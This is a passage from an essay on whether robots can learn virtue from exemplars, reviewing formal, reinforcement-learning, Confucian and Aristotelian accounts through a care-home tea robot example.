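Programmers had often modelled ethical theories about rules or consequences, but seldom virtue ethics, which concerns what people are like more than which acts they perform. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) tried to address this by writing part of Zagzebski's theory in a formal logic. The logic has symbols for what an agent believes, knows or perceives at a given time, so that a program can draw conclusions from them. The researchers suggest that people might find a robot with stable, consistent traits easier to understand and predict, though they do not argue that virtue ethics is the best theory for robots.

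They begin by giving every state of affairs f a utility μ(f, y), a number for how good it is at time y. An action e at time t starts some states and ends others. Its total utility, up to some horizon H, is:

ν(e, t) = the sum, over every moment y from t + 1 to H, of [μ(f, y) for each state f that e starts − μ(f, y) for each state f that e ends]

The other definitions build on this one. The researchers adapted a psychological model that defines admiration as approving of someone else's praiseworthy action.

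| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Admiration | The learner is pleased, and believes that someone else has done something with a total utility above zero |
| Exemplar | Someone whose actions the learner has admired at least n times |
| Trait | A kind of situation paired with a kind of action. A person has the trait if she has acted in that way in at least m situations of that kind |
| Learning a trait | If the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait, the learner acts in the same way whenever that kind of situation arises |
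| Virtuous person | Someone who is an exemplar for at least n agents |
| Virtue | A trait that at least n virtuous agents have |

Suppose the tea robot watches Ruth on her rounds and adds up utility over a horizon of three ten-minute periods. Its designer has set the utility per period at 2 for privacy between a resident and her visitor, 1 for tea that has arrived or is on its way, and −2 for a stranger in the room during a private talk. Ruth opens a door, finds the resident in tears with a visitor, and backs out with the tray. She has given them privacy and stopped the tea delivery, so her action scores 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. The robot admires her, in this technical sense, if it also registers as pleased. Another carer who walks in and serves the tea scores 3 × (1 − 2) = −3, and the robot does not admire him.

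If n is 3, Ruth becomes an exemplar after two more admired actions, which need not resemble the first. She might fetch a second cup for a visitor or sit with a man who has had no visitors. The robot then identifies her traits by anti-unification, which means comparing several records, keeping what they share and replacing the rest with variables. Ruth withdrew when Mrs Hall was crying with her son and when Mr Lowe was crying with his wife. The software generalises these records into the rule that she withdraws when *x* is crying with a visitor *y*, and from then on the robot does the same.

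Two cases were enough here, whereas the methods in the previous sections needed hours of recordings. Govindarajulu and colleagues wanted a method that needs few examples because people seem to learn virtue from a few instances, or from instruction. But two cases provide little information about exceptions. For example, the robot would also withdraw when *y* is making *x* cry by asking for money. The researchers acknowledge that the formalisation lacks an account of uncertainty, so it cannot represent doubt about whether a new case resembles the old ones.

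Another difficulty is that the robot doesn't restrict itself to the traits it admires. Once Ruth is an exemplar, it adopts any habit it believes she has, including leaving the medicine trolley in the middle of the corridor. The definition of a virtue would help, since few other admired people leave the trolley there, but the learning rule makes no use of that definition. (The printed formula for a virtue also omits the word "virtuous", so any habit that n agents share would qualify. The sentence introducing it makes the intention clear.)

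The researchers tested their definitions in a small simulation of a marketplace. A seller has a new item and an old one, and describes both honestly. An observer who regards the seller as an exemplar learns a form of honesty from this. When someone asks the observer about a third item, which is old, the observer truthfully says so. The program took 3.6 seconds to prove that the observer would answer this way. The definitions therefore fit together well enough for a computer to reason with them, at least in one simple case. But the researchers had specified in advance that the seller was an exemplar, so the program did not have to identify one.

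### Whether good and bad have to come first

Before presenting their own account of virtue, Govindarajulu and colleagues considered one by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. He starts with a set of good and bad states of affairs, and defines virtue as loving the good ones or hating the bad ones, and vice as the reverse. Virtues then count as good states too, so loving another person's kindness is a further virtue, and so on. The researchers like this recursive structure but object that someone has to specify the basic goods and bads beforehand. They also suspect that the account reduces to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results.

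The same complaint applies to their own formalisation. The robot admired Ruth only because its designer had valued privacy at 2 and tea at 1. Suppose the home's manager has tea's value raised to 3 after complaints that it is late. Ruth's withdrawal now scores 3 × (2 − 3) = −3, and the carer who walked in scores 3 × (3 − 2) = 3. After three such afternoons, he becomes the robot's exemplar and the robot learns to walk in as he did, even though it has followed every definition correctly.

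Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of these utilities to future work, although the choice of exemplar depends entirely on it. Stenseke (2021) objects in *Artificial virtuous agents* that consequentialism seems to drive their model more than virtue ethics does. In Zagzebski's theory, people first admire someone and then learn what is good by studying that person. The formalisation reverses this order, since the robot needs a measure of what is good before it can admire anyone.

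The method still has an advantage, because the designer needs utilities only for enough clear cases to identify Ruth. The robot can then follow her in matters to which nobody has assigned a utility, such as how long to wait before knocking again. Care home staff could probably agree on utilities for a dozen obvious cases much more easily than for every case. The method does assume that people who behave well in obvious cases also behave well in subtle ones. That is plausible for Ruth, but less so for a carer who is careful mainly when the manager is nearby.

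I think the better fix is to let people decide whom to admire. Residents and staff could name the person they would most want at the door on a bad afternoon, and the robot would take their answers as given. The robot would then not need its own utilities to find an exemplar, and the method would be much closer to what Zagzebski had in mind.

### Looking exemplars up in a database

Mabaso develops a proposal of this kind and argues that exemplarism suits robots better than other forms of virtue ethics. One reason is that it is simpler to put into practice, since nobody knows how to program courage or compassion, but engineers know something about training a machine on examples. The other is that a robot that follows the people a community admires should meet that community's expectations. A robot that judged its actions mainly by its own motives, as another branch of virtue ethics recommends,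 could easily fail to meet them.

Critics reply that a community has no single set of values for a robot to learn. Mabaso uses Zagzebski's point about water to answer that people can identify good and bad examples without agreeing on a definition, and that a robot could combine many such judgments. This helps more when people agree about Ruth but can't say why than when they disagree about her.

To show how it might work, Mabaso imagines Robo-teacher, which teaches mathematics to a class of 20. One disruptive pupil, Nancy, takes up more than half of a 40-minute lesson, and another child's parent demands that the school expel her or that the robot handle her better. The manufacturer keeps a database of good and bad human teachers and scores each on how well they have dealt with morally difficult situations, perhaps by combining feedback from teachers, pupils and parents. Robo-teacher can't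 feel admiration, so it searches for high-scoring teachers, perhaps in similar schools with similar class sizes. It learns from how they handled such pupils and plans its own response, which might be to encourage Nancy, ignore her or send her out.

The scheme is simple because it uses a rating in place of admiration, so the choice of exemplar depends on what the rating measures. Suppose it measures the parents' average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. One teacher has a child like Nancy expelled. The other 19 families are pleased and give him 4, while the child's parents give him 1, for an average of 3.85. A second teacher spends a difficult term winning the child over. The 19 families give her 3.5 and the child's parents give her 5, for an average of about 3.58, so Robo-teacher would take the first teacher as its exemplar.

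A care home would have an even harder time, because many of the residents who most need tact can't fill in a form. Their relatives would do it for them, and might give the highest ratings to the carers who are best with relatives. The home could improve on this by asking narrower questions, such as who calms a particular resident when she is frightened, and by having an experienced nurse sit in on some visits.

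Mabaso also wants the robot to learn from many teachers, so that it doesn't parrot one person or pick up the prejudices of one school. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the reason for using exemplars. In a care home with 40 carers, the best two may not produce enough records of difficult afternoons. The best 20 would be half the carers, and some of them probably talk over the residents.

### Habituation and a modern Plutarch

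Once a robot has its exemplars, it still has to learn from them. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) draw on Aristotle, who thought that people become virtuous through habituation, practising good conduct until it comes naturally. He also thought that the young lack practical wisdom because it requires experience of many particular situations. Berberich and Diepold see a close parallel in machine learning, where a program improves at a task through experience. They conclude that engineers should build a robot that can form dispositions and put it in surroundings where it will form good ones, rather than try to attach an ethics module to a finished robot.

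They favour reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to choose those that earn more. Other people's reactions could supply some of the reward, so that a resident's sharp "not now" would count against the tea robot's decision to enter. The robot could also review its own visits in the evening and mark itself down for the bad ones. But many residents never complain, and a robot with poor judgment will misjudge its own visits. Exemplars can help when feedback is missing or unreliable. The robot would use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what Ruth is trying to achieve, and then practise achieving it.

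Berberich and Diepold's most useful suggestion for the tea robot is to teach it what to notice. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, it is harder to look up from one's phone and notice her than to decide that one should stand up. They think most moral situations in ordinary life are like this, and the one behind the resident's door certainly is. Researchers already train models of visual attention on records of where people look in a picture, and Berberich and Diepold propose something similar for morally important features. A care home could have Ruth wear eye-tracking glasses on her rounds. If she looks at faces before she looks for a place to put the tray, the robot could learn to do that too. She may never have noticed this part of her skill herself, and records of her actions alone would leave it out.

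They also discuss how particular virtues would look in a machine. A care robot should have gentleness, which Aristotle places between irritability and passivity. A gentle person gets angry at the right things and to the right degree. On this view, a robot that quietly backed away from a visitor bullying a resident would lack gentleness.

Learning from moral exemplars requires data, and exemplars supply very little. Berberich and Diepold first consider the lives of admired people in history, as told in scripture or by the ancient biographer Plutarch, whose readers hoped to become better by reading him. Each culture might even vote on which figures its machines should follow. But Berberich and Diepold judge that these records are too few for a robot to learn from reliably, and that the situations in them are too unlike present-day ones, such as delivering tea.

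Berberich and Diepold propose a "modern Plutarch", a collection of recordings that members of the public would make of themselves in a standard set of situations. These people would not always act ideally, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded.

This solves the shortage of data, but the robot would no longer be learning from exemplars. The participants would be ordinary people on their best behaviour, and the robot would learn what they think others approve of. The recordings could still be useful. A carer who knows the camera is on will probably stop talking over the residents, so the recordings would omit some of the bad habits found in ordinary footage. But they would not include Ruth's way of handling the weeping resident unless Ruth happened to take part.

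The engineers also point out that a robot trained in this way can't easily give reasons for what it does. A robot with rules can cite the rule it followed, but one that learned from exemplars would have to explain how its experience had shaped its dispositions. If those dispositions are spread across a neural network, hardly anyone could follow the explanation. The robot could tell a resident's family that Ruth would have done the same, which is some kind of answer, but Ruth wasn't there and might disagree.

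### Virtues in a simulated world

Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, worked out a more detailed design. He thinks a machine can't rely on exemplars alone, because people disagree about who counts as one. He therefore gives each agent a goal, such as receiving praise and avoiding blame, and a running score of how well it is achieving that goal. The goal stands in for what Aristotle called *eudaimonia*, or flourishing.

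In this design, one neural network sorts each situation by the virtue it calls for. A second network, which represents that virtue, chooses the action. Another network classifies the outcome. The software then strengthens the tendency to act that way if the agent's score has risen, or weakens it if the score has fallen. One agent treats another as an exemplar if they have the same goal and the other has a higher score. This works between machines that can read each other's goals and scores, but people don't have a score for a robot to read.

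Stenseke's objection to the 2019 formalisation also applies to his own work, since his agents learn from outcomes that someone has defined as good. He replies that outcomes only guide the learning, and that the agent's character produces the action. This is a fair description of how the software works, but the designer still has to choose the goal, as Stenseke acknowledges.

In 2022 he tried out a simplified version in BridgeWorld, a simulation of a hundred agents who live on an island without food. Food grows on one of four other islands and moves every four days. Each day the agents cross bridges to look for it, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. They can ask each other where the food is, call for help when they fall in, and beg when they are hungry.

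Each agent's character consists of three numbers between −1 and +1, for honesty, generosity and courage. An agent with honesty above zero tells others where the food is if it knows, and one with honesty below zero lies. An agent with generosity above zero gives food to beggars. An agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, which also varies between −1 and +1.

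The best level of courage can be calculated from the odds of a rescue. If the current has strength s, an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2. Both agents live if it succeeds and drown if it fails, so on average 2 × (1 − s)/2 = 1 − s survive. If the agent does nothing and nobody else helps, one survives. An attempt therefore saves lives on average only when s is below zero, and the best level of courage is about zero. This is midway between cowardice and recklessness, where Aristotle said a virtue should be.

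The agents had one of three goals: their own interest, praise from others, or a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. Each time an agent responded to another, the software adjusted the relevant virtue by 0.1, depending on whether the response had served the agent's goal. In half of these runs, the agents could also learn from exemplars. The software paired each agent with another at random, and if the other had a higher score, the agent copied all three of the other's virtues. New agents replaced those that died, and usually had the average virtues of two other agents. Each version ran ten times, for 1,000 days each time.

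| Goal | Death rate without exemplars | Death rate with exemplars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own interest | 3.04 | 4.08 | +34% |
| Praise from others | 2.22 | 2.29 | +3% |
| Selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | 1.80 | −2% |

In a further version, the agents had no goal and learned nothing, and the rate was 2.45. (The rates appear to be deaths per day divided by five, so about 15 selfish agents died each day without exemplars and about 20 with them.)

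Exemplars lowered the death rate only for agents with mixed aims. The reduction was slight, but it is probably real because the ten repetitions varied so little. Among selfish agents, exemplars raised the death rate substantially. The selfish agents with high scores had been good at looking after themselves, and copying them spread that ability through the population. As with the manager who raised the value of tea, the quality of the exemplars depended on the measure used to select them.

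Agents that learned from praise did only about 10% better than agents that learned nothing, which is more surprising because praise seems a reasonable guide to good conduct. They did poorly apparently because praise encouraged them to attempt hopeless rescues and to give away food they needed. A tea robot that learned from residents' thanks might make the milder mistake of hovering over people who thank it out of politeness.

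An agent can also score highly by luck. Stenseke had suggested guarding against this, for example by requiring a score too high for luck to explain, but the simulation did not include such a condition.

BridgeWorld shows that a program can represent virtues as dispositions, adjust them through experience and spread them by imitation, but it offers little support for the larger claim that a robot could learn tact this way. Every situation is already labelled as a matter of courage, generosity or honesty, so agents never have to recognise which virtue applies, and the virtues never conflict. The exact percentages also mean little outside the simulation, because the settings were chosen to make drowning and starvation equally common. The study notes that a low death rate does not capture respect, equality or justice, and the resident behind the door mostly wants respect.

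All the agents in a run also had the same goal, whereas a care home employs both Ruth and the colleagues who talk over residents. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) is closer to that situation. Its learning agents had different moral outlooks and chose partners for repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Some kinds of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. If anything similar happens among people, a robot that behaved like Ruth might have some effect on her colleagues.

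### Ritual, roles and the good instructor

Confucians expect good company to make people better. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) argue in *Confucian Robot Ethics* that designers should aim for robots that work reliably and also help the people around them become better. They cite a feature of Amazon's voice assistant that encourages people to speak to it politely. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong thinks a Confucian could have designed this feature.

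Ritual gives a learner access to exemplars it has never met. Zhu and colleagues trace its norms to historical tradition, and a custom such as knocking and waiting can be seen as something considerate people worked out long ago and handed down. The learner should observe how people treat each other, reflect on whether this accords with ritual, and then test its understanding in practice, rather than absorb customs passively. A robot that did this in the care home would compare the staff's habit of talking over residents with the older courtesy of letting people finish, and could choose to let residents finish.

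Zhu and colleagues favour the interpretation that duties come from roles. Being a father is a fact about someone, but it also brings expectations about what a good father does. He learns to meet them more by dealing with his daughter than by reading books. A robot's designer has to decide which roles it may occupy, such as subordinate, teammate or friend. A Confucian friend has a duty to object when the other person is about to do wrong, so a robot in that role should speak up more often than one that is only a servant.

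Zhu and colleagues adopt the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's three principles for such a robot. Above all, it must fulfil its assigned role. It should avoid causing people the greatest displeasure when it has other options. It must also help people improve morally, unless that conflicts with the first two principles, and it must refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them.

These principles give different answers for the tea robot depending on how one describes its job. If its role is to deliver tea, it should go in, because fulfilling the role comes before sparing the resident's feelings. If its role is to help care for her, it should withdraw, because that is part of doing the job well. A Confucian would prefer the second description, since a role includes an idea of how to fill it well. The obvious source of that idea is people like Ruth who have filled the role admirably.

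The researchers tested one small consequence of this approach. They imagined a robot instructor that someone asks to help with cheating. It could refuse by naming the rule, with "Wouldn't that be cheating?", or by appealing to its role, with "Would a good instructor do that?" In their preliminary results, people thought the robot fulfilled its role better when it appealed to that role. The researchers had also hoped this reply would make people reflect more on their own conduct, but found no evidence that it did.

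### The exemplary professional

Anthropic similarly asks its language model, Claude, to consider what an exemplary professional would do. It does so in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants the model to behave. A designer who consults a language model about the scene at the door could ask what an exemplary nurse would do with the tray.

This avoids the shortage of data that worried Berberich and Diepold, since a language model's training text includes memoirs by nurses and professional codes of conduct. It also resembles Zagzebski's pointing, because the phrase "an exemplary nurse" can guide the model without anyone having to define good nursing. And it covers the limits of a role as well as the kindness the role calls for. For example, an exemplary nurse would notice that the resident was due a tablet, but an exemplary tea server would fetch the nurse.

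Ruth is a real person whom researchers can keep studying, whereas the exemplary nurse is a composite of what people have written. If people have written a lot about self-sacrifice and very little about how long to stand in a doorway, the composite will have the same bias. Studying the composite more closely will not correct this, so someone would have to compare the model's answers with what Ruth does.

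Researchers could fairly easily test whether appealing to an exemplar changes what a model chooses. They could write 200 scenes from care homes and have the model choose an action in each, once with the instruction to be tactful and once with the instruction to act as an exemplary nurse would. Experienced nurses would then say which action they preferred, without knowing which instruction had produced it. If the wording made no difference, they would prefer the action produced by the exemplary-nurse instruction in about half of the scenes, give or take 7 percentage points, so 60% would be hard to explain by chance.

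The nurses should see only the model's actions, not its explanations, because mentioning a nurse might change how the model justifies carrying in the tea more than whether it carries it in.

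## The case that imitation cannot produce virtue

Suppose the nurses in such a test always preferred the robot's choice, and the robot then treated the weeping resident exactly as Ruth would have. Its conduct would be as good as hers, but many philosophers would still deny that the robot was kind, for reasons that go back to Aristotle.

### Aristotle's three conditions

In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (*Moral Virtue* in Standard Ebooks' English edition), Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts. He then raises the puzzle that anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically would seem to be a grammarian.

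He replies that this is wrong even for grammar. A man can write a correct sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to write. He is a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge.

Aristotle adds that virtue demands more than skill does. A well-made bowl is good whatever the potter was thinking. But to do a just act justly, a person has to meet three conditions:

- She knows what she is doing.
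- She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
- She acts from a firm and stable character.

A skill requires only the knowledge. For virtue, Aristotle thinks, knowledge matters little and the other two conditions are all-important.

Ruth meets all three conditions when she backs out of the resident's room. She knows that she is giving two people their privacy, she does it because they need it, and she would do the same for a resident she disliked. A colleague who can't bear scenes might back out with the same words to spare himself. Another carer is considerate only when she is in a good mood. She may mean it each time, but consideration is not yet part of her character.

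### Whose virtue a teleoperated robot shows

A teleoperated robot is much like Aristotle's man who writes what somebody tells him to write. When the operator makes it withdraw, the robot meets none of Aristotle's three conditions for virtuous action. The operator may meet all of them, and then the act is an exercise of her virtue, just as a tactful telephone call is an exercise of the caller's.

The knowledge condition is harder for her to meet than it would be if she were at the door. If the company has disabled the microphone, she may think she is leaving a resident with a comforting visitor when the visitor is a bully. Her intentions are good, but she doesn't fully know what she is doing. So a better view of the room makes her more effective and also gives her a chance to act well.

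When a robot has learned to act alone, no person is controlling it as it acts. Schuurman (2023) suggests the term "virtue-by-proxy" for cases where virtuous programmers design a system to mimic certain virtues. The robot's engineers may well have been conscientious, and Ruth was certainly kind to the people in the recordings, but none of them decided to leave this resident in peace. A printed condolence card is similar, since its writer may have meant every word without knowing who would die. The card can still comfort someone, but much of the comfort comes from the friend who chose to send it, and no one makes a similar choice when the robot acts.

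### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

The philosopher Roger Crisp distinguishes doing a virtuous action from acting virtuously, which Aristotle's puzzle treats as the same thing. A virtuous action is what the circumstances require and what a virtuous person would do in them. To act virtuously, someone must also do it for the right reasons and from a firm disposition. Aristotelian critics of virtuous robots build on this distinction to argue that a robot can learn to behave as a virtuous person does but can't be virtuous, because virtue requires doing the right action with the right feeling and in the right way.

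The critics argue that present AI systems are not virtuous because they have no feelings. They expect defenders to object that this sets a standard only humans could meet, so they put feeling aside and argue that robots fall short of virtue even when judged only by what they do.

The critics first ask whether a robot acts at all. A passer-by could push a child out of the path of a vehicle on purpose, or a rolling stone could knock the child clear by chance. A robot that pushes the child because of a fixed rule about pushing children seems closer to the stone, while one that works out what to do from a general aim of protecting children seems closer to the passer-by. The critics are willing to say that the second robot acts. They even allow that AI might soon meet Aristotle's first two conditions, if it doesn't already.

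They think it fails the third, because character belongs to a whole life and no single performance shows it. Aristotle had more in mind than repeating the same behaviour, which a robot can do more steadily than any nurse. Once engineers stop training a policy, it will respond to the same picture in the same way ten years later. A kind person stays kind when she is tired or when nobody thanks her, and her manners don't change overnight, as a robot's can after a software update. If a tea robot learned its manners from demonstrations labelled for quality, as Physical Intelligence's model learned its chores, its courtesy would depend on the label in its instructions, which is easier to change than anything Ruth's courtesy depends on.

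The critics next argue that a machine doesn't deliberate the way a good person does. When Ruth sees two people who need privacy, their need moves her to respect it, and she doesn't have to persuade herself. Aristotelians contrast someone like her with a merely self-controlled person, who does the right thing but has to struggle against a wish to do otherwise. The critics argue that a machine is like neither of them, because it computes a response from its training data, which is different from attending to particular people and their reasons. They think it is too simple to say, as other philosophers have, that a machine can't act for reasons because it only follows the rules in its program. Trained networks often do things that nobody programmed or predicted.

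This inference from how a system works to what it is responding to is too hasty. Ruth's brain cells exchange electrical signals, but nobody concludes that she is deliberating about voltages. Similarly, we can't tell from the arithmetic in a neural network whether the robot withdrew because two people needed privacy.

A behavioural clone may rely on anything in the image that helps it predict the operator's action. If visitors mostly come in the late afternoon, the robot may learn to withdraw when the light is low. It would then do the right thing for a reason unrelated to the people in the room. Engineers can check for this by turning on a lamp while visitors are present and seeing whether the robot still withdraws.

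Finally, the critics argue that a robot lacks practical wisdom, which they think a person can acquire only by living. Practical wisdom draws on a person's history, self-knowledge and some idea of how to live. Engineers have no fixed body of moral truths to train a machine on, and a moral decision does not end in a win or a loss as a chess game does. So a machine could acquire at most a functional version of practical wisdom, which would be competence without understanding. The lack of agreed answers seems less important here than the robot's lack of lived experience, because nobody gave Ruth a set of answers either.

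### Why the critics think it matters

The critics think the distinction should affect which jobs people give to robots, even if the resident gets her privacy either way. In their view, a robot that only reproduces the outward form of good judgment should not have a role that requires moral understanding. They also want people to be careful with words like "kind", since people already tend to see intentions and feelings in machines that have none.

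Another concern is friendship, which in the best kind Aristotle describes involves each friend wishing the other well for the other's own sake. A lonely resident who sees the tea robot every day may come to think it is fond of her. On the critics' view, the robot would not return her affection. Somebody should tell her this, even if the robot has good manners.

The critics also think it more promising to design robots that help people develop their own characters. They accept that habitually abusing a robot may make someone crueller to people, while being kind to one does little to make anyone kinder, partly because a wise person would know that the robot does not need kindness.

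They do not rule out virtuous machines in the distant future. Such a machine might have to weigh its own goals and happiness against other people's and choose between them. But a machine that can choose well can also choose badly, so anyone who built one would also have made a vicious robot possible.

### People begin by copying too

A common reply is that people also start by imitating, so if imitation ruled out virtue, nobody would be virtuous. Aristotle compares acquiring virtue to learning a craft, since we become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp. A small child says "thank you" because her father tells her to. By Aristotle's standard she is not yet grateful, or even polite, but this is how she will become both.

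Mendieta and Wagner (2024) develop a version of this view in *The Aristotelian Robot*. They think Aristotle offers the most promising approach to building moral robots. They argue that people become moral through other people rather than being born moral, that feeling plays a part in this before reasoning does, and that people gradually build a moral self out of stories.

The Confucian philosopher Mencius was even more encouraging about imitation. When a man asked him whether anyone could become a Yao, one of the legendary sage kings, Mencius replied that if the man wore Yao's clothes, spoke Yao's words and acted as Yao acted, he would be Yao.

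The critics answer that a robot's learning is only training, like teaching a dog with rewards. Aristotle's test for a settled habit, which is whether the person enjoys acting on it, helps explain the difference. Someone who abstains is temperate only if they are glad to do so. The child at first says "thank you" for her father's approval, but as she grows up she says it because she is pleased with the person who helped her. Practice has changed what she feels as well as what she does. In a robot, practice changes the numbers that determine its next action, and nobody has shown that it changes anything else.

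Mencius also assumed that his listener, like everyone, already had the beginnings of goodness, such as the alarm people feel when they suddenly see a child about to fall into a well. Copying Yao would strengthen those beginnings. So the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks copying can never lead to virtue, but it does not show that copying is enough by itself. If feeling comes before reason in moral development, as Mendieta and Wagner believe, a robot without feelings would lack the first stage.

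### Clockwork courage

Robots might also have virtues of a different kind. In *Clockwork Courage*, Okamoto (2023) defends this view against two objections that together seem to leave a robot's designer with no acceptable option.

The first argument is that a virtue helps its possessor to flourish, and a robot is a tool, with no life that could go well or badly. A hammer that drives nails perfectly is an excellent hammer, but nobody thinks it is morally excellent. The second is that if a robot did have its own happiness to pursue, it would be wrong to build it for a job. Okamoto takes an example from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, in which a robotic clown invents new acts and is generous to its colleagues, but its owners will never let it resign. If the clown can have virtues, its owners are treating it as a slave.

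Okamoto answers that robots can have "virtual virtues", which aim at the well-being of the people around them. The clown has no happiness of its own for its owners to sacrifice. A care robot differs from a hammer because its work consists largely of treating people well, so it can't excel at that work without doing what is ethically desirable.

This escapes the dilemma, provided the robot has no interests. Okamoto is less convincing about deception. He accepts that a robot's virtues may be only apparent, but thinks appearance is enough for a machine whose purpose includes imitating people. That may be enough for the robot, but the resident may want to know whether anyone in the room feels sorry for her. Her carers could tell her the truth and let her decide how much she values the robot's manners.

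*A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (2024) predicts that the special virtues of a much more advanced AI would be very unlike ours, because its body, needs and sense of time would be so different. Even the tea robot shows some of this difference, since it can wait outside a door for an hour without getting bored. An Aristotelian might say that the robot has nothing to be patient about, even though people would naturally call this patience.

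Okamoto also draws on the philosopher Julia Driver's definition of a moral virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good in normal circumstances. This functionalist definition avoids the problem of what is going on inside the robot, because it defines a virtue by its effects. If the robot's disposition to withdraw reliably spares people distress, it needs nothing more to count as a virtue.

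Okamoto requires a virtue to guide good judgment in every situation, even if its possessor has only one job. This answers the objection that his account makes virtue too easy to attain, so that even a sprinkler system would count as brave because it reliably does good. He distinguishes virtue from skill, such as a soldier's ability to shoot well. The same demanding standard has to apply to robots, so a robot that is tactful at bedroom doors but not in the dining room has a skill. By his own account, whether any robot has a virtual virtue depends on how widely its good conduct extends, and none of the robots in the experiments so far has come close to the range he requires.

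### The vessel and the village worthy

Confucius said that the exemplary person, the *junzi*, "is not a vessel" (*Analects* 2.12), meaning a utensil made for a particular use. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, explains why this saying leads many Confucian scholars to regard a virtuous machine as a contradiction in terms. He takes a vessel to be a confined tool that delivers only the appearance of virtue. A person develops Confucian virtues by being somebody's daughter, colleague or friend. A program that has no such relationships has no way to learn or practise these virtues.

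Seok does not think the contradiction is real. In his view, the saying counts against robots that run on a fixed list of moral rules, but much less against robots that learn through particular roles and relationships. He observes that chatbots usually treat users generically and anonymously. An AI system could instead learn what it owes to one person as her companion or adviser. For the tea robot, this might mean knowing that this resident hates being seen crying, and remembering that her sister died last week.

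That would make the robot more tactful. It is less clear that it would have a relationship with the resident in the Confucian sense, since everything it knows about her could be in her file. Seok himself leaves open whether a computer could have the inner dedication of the heart-mind, which Confucians regard as the single seat of thought and feeling.

A second Confucian warning applies more directly to imitation. Confucius called the village worthy "the thief of virtue" (*Analects* 17.13). Mencius discusses the remark with his student Wan Zhang, who is puzzled because the whole village calls such men good (*Mencius* 7B37, quoted in translation on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way). Mencius agrees that a critic would find nothing to criticise in them. They follow the customs of the day and ask why anyone should aim for more. But their principles, he says, only look like honesty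 and good faith. He explains that Confucius hated such resemblances as a farmer hates a weed he could mistake for his crop.

This is an uncomfortably accurate description of a robot trained to do whatever most people do, or whatever earns the best ratings. Stenseke's praise-seeking agents had a related fault.

Engineers can avoid some of this by choosing a better person for the robot to imitate. A robot that learned from the colleague who ordered a bullying son out of the building would not be trying to please everybody. So the warning is a stronger objection to training robots to win approval than to imitation in general.

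However, Confucius accused these men of theft as well as mediocrity. A convincing imitation can take the place of the real thing. If the home's manager came to regard the robot as kind, he might see less need for Ruth. This danger increases as the imitation improves, so choosing a better exemplar would not remove it.

### The judgment of a nice teenager

Even a robot that imitated the best people might miss what made them good. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons base their argument on Aristotle's distinction between natural and full virtue. Someone with natural virtue has good habits and reacts well to events, while someone with full virtue also has the practical wisdom to tell what to do when habits aren't enough. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse illustrates the difference with nice adolescents, who want to do the right thing but can't always see what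 it is.

Groff and Symons are willing to suppose that a machine could reach the level of a nice teenager. Because habits are regular, a model trained on many admirable decisions might learn which response is probably proper in a given kind of situation. They would consider this a remarkable achievement. But they argue that machine learning can't go further, because practical wisdom is neither a rule nor a generalisation from examples. The rule "do what the wise person would do" is correct, but it is useless to a programmer because there is no further rule for working out what the wise person would do.

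Groff and Symons support this with cases in which values compete. In one, a woman has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away, but then gets the chance to see Primus, a band she has wanted to hear all her life, which would mean staying overnight. At least some people would forgive her for going. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and they expect a machine to be equally rigid.

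Groff and Symons illustrate the difficulty with an example from medicine. Engineers could train a system on examples of respect for individual patients and on examples of fairness across a population. When the two conflict, the system needs a way to decide which comes first. It could learn this from a third set of examples, but Groff and Symons ask whether that ability would itself need to be ranked against others.

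Their main example of a real system is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in 2022 to follow 19 rules. They report that it followed the rules fairly reliably but could not decide between two that conflicted. This evidence is now old. Language models in late 2026 can discuss the geraniums and the concert at length, usually without just insisting on a view.

Engineers can also avoid the threatened regress by training the model on cases in which both respect and fairness are at stake, together with what an experienced doctor decided in each. The model will learn some way of weighing the two from those decisions, though not necessarily a good one. Engineers then don't need to teach each value separately and find a third set of examples to rank them.

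Groff and Symons could reply that the model would still be generalising, and that practical wisdom is by definition something else. This would protect their conclusion, but it would also mean that nobody could tell from Ruth's conduct that she had practical wisdom in this sense, because any finite record of what she has done also fits some general rule, if a sufficiently complicated one. Groff and Symons recognise that their argument works only for people who accept something like Aristotle's account, and that a utilitarian or a Kantian would see little need for the distinction.

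Their remark about conformity doesn't depend on the definition. They point out that teenagers are easily influenced by their friends, and that machine learning is designed to produce whatever is normal or probable in its training data. They argue that a system that can't criticise its own training will be guided almost entirely by conformism. Such a system would resemble Mencius's village worthy, who seems virtuous because he conforms to the people around him.

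### An ideal that nobody expects to reach

Practical wisdom may still be a useful goal even if robots cannot attain it. Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, thinks that designers must aim for it. Any important situation comes only once in a lifetime, he argues, so what a robot has learned from earlier ones will never be fully sufficient. Without an artificial version of practical wisdom, he expects the attempt to bring social robots into daily life to fail. He turns to John Dewey, who tried to explain practical wisdom as a natural ability. If Dewey was right, other kinds of agent might have it too.

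Sullins may ask too much. Ruth's experience is not wholly sufficient either, yet she does very well. A robot could be useful in daily life if its experience were sufficient on most afternoons and it called an operator on the others.

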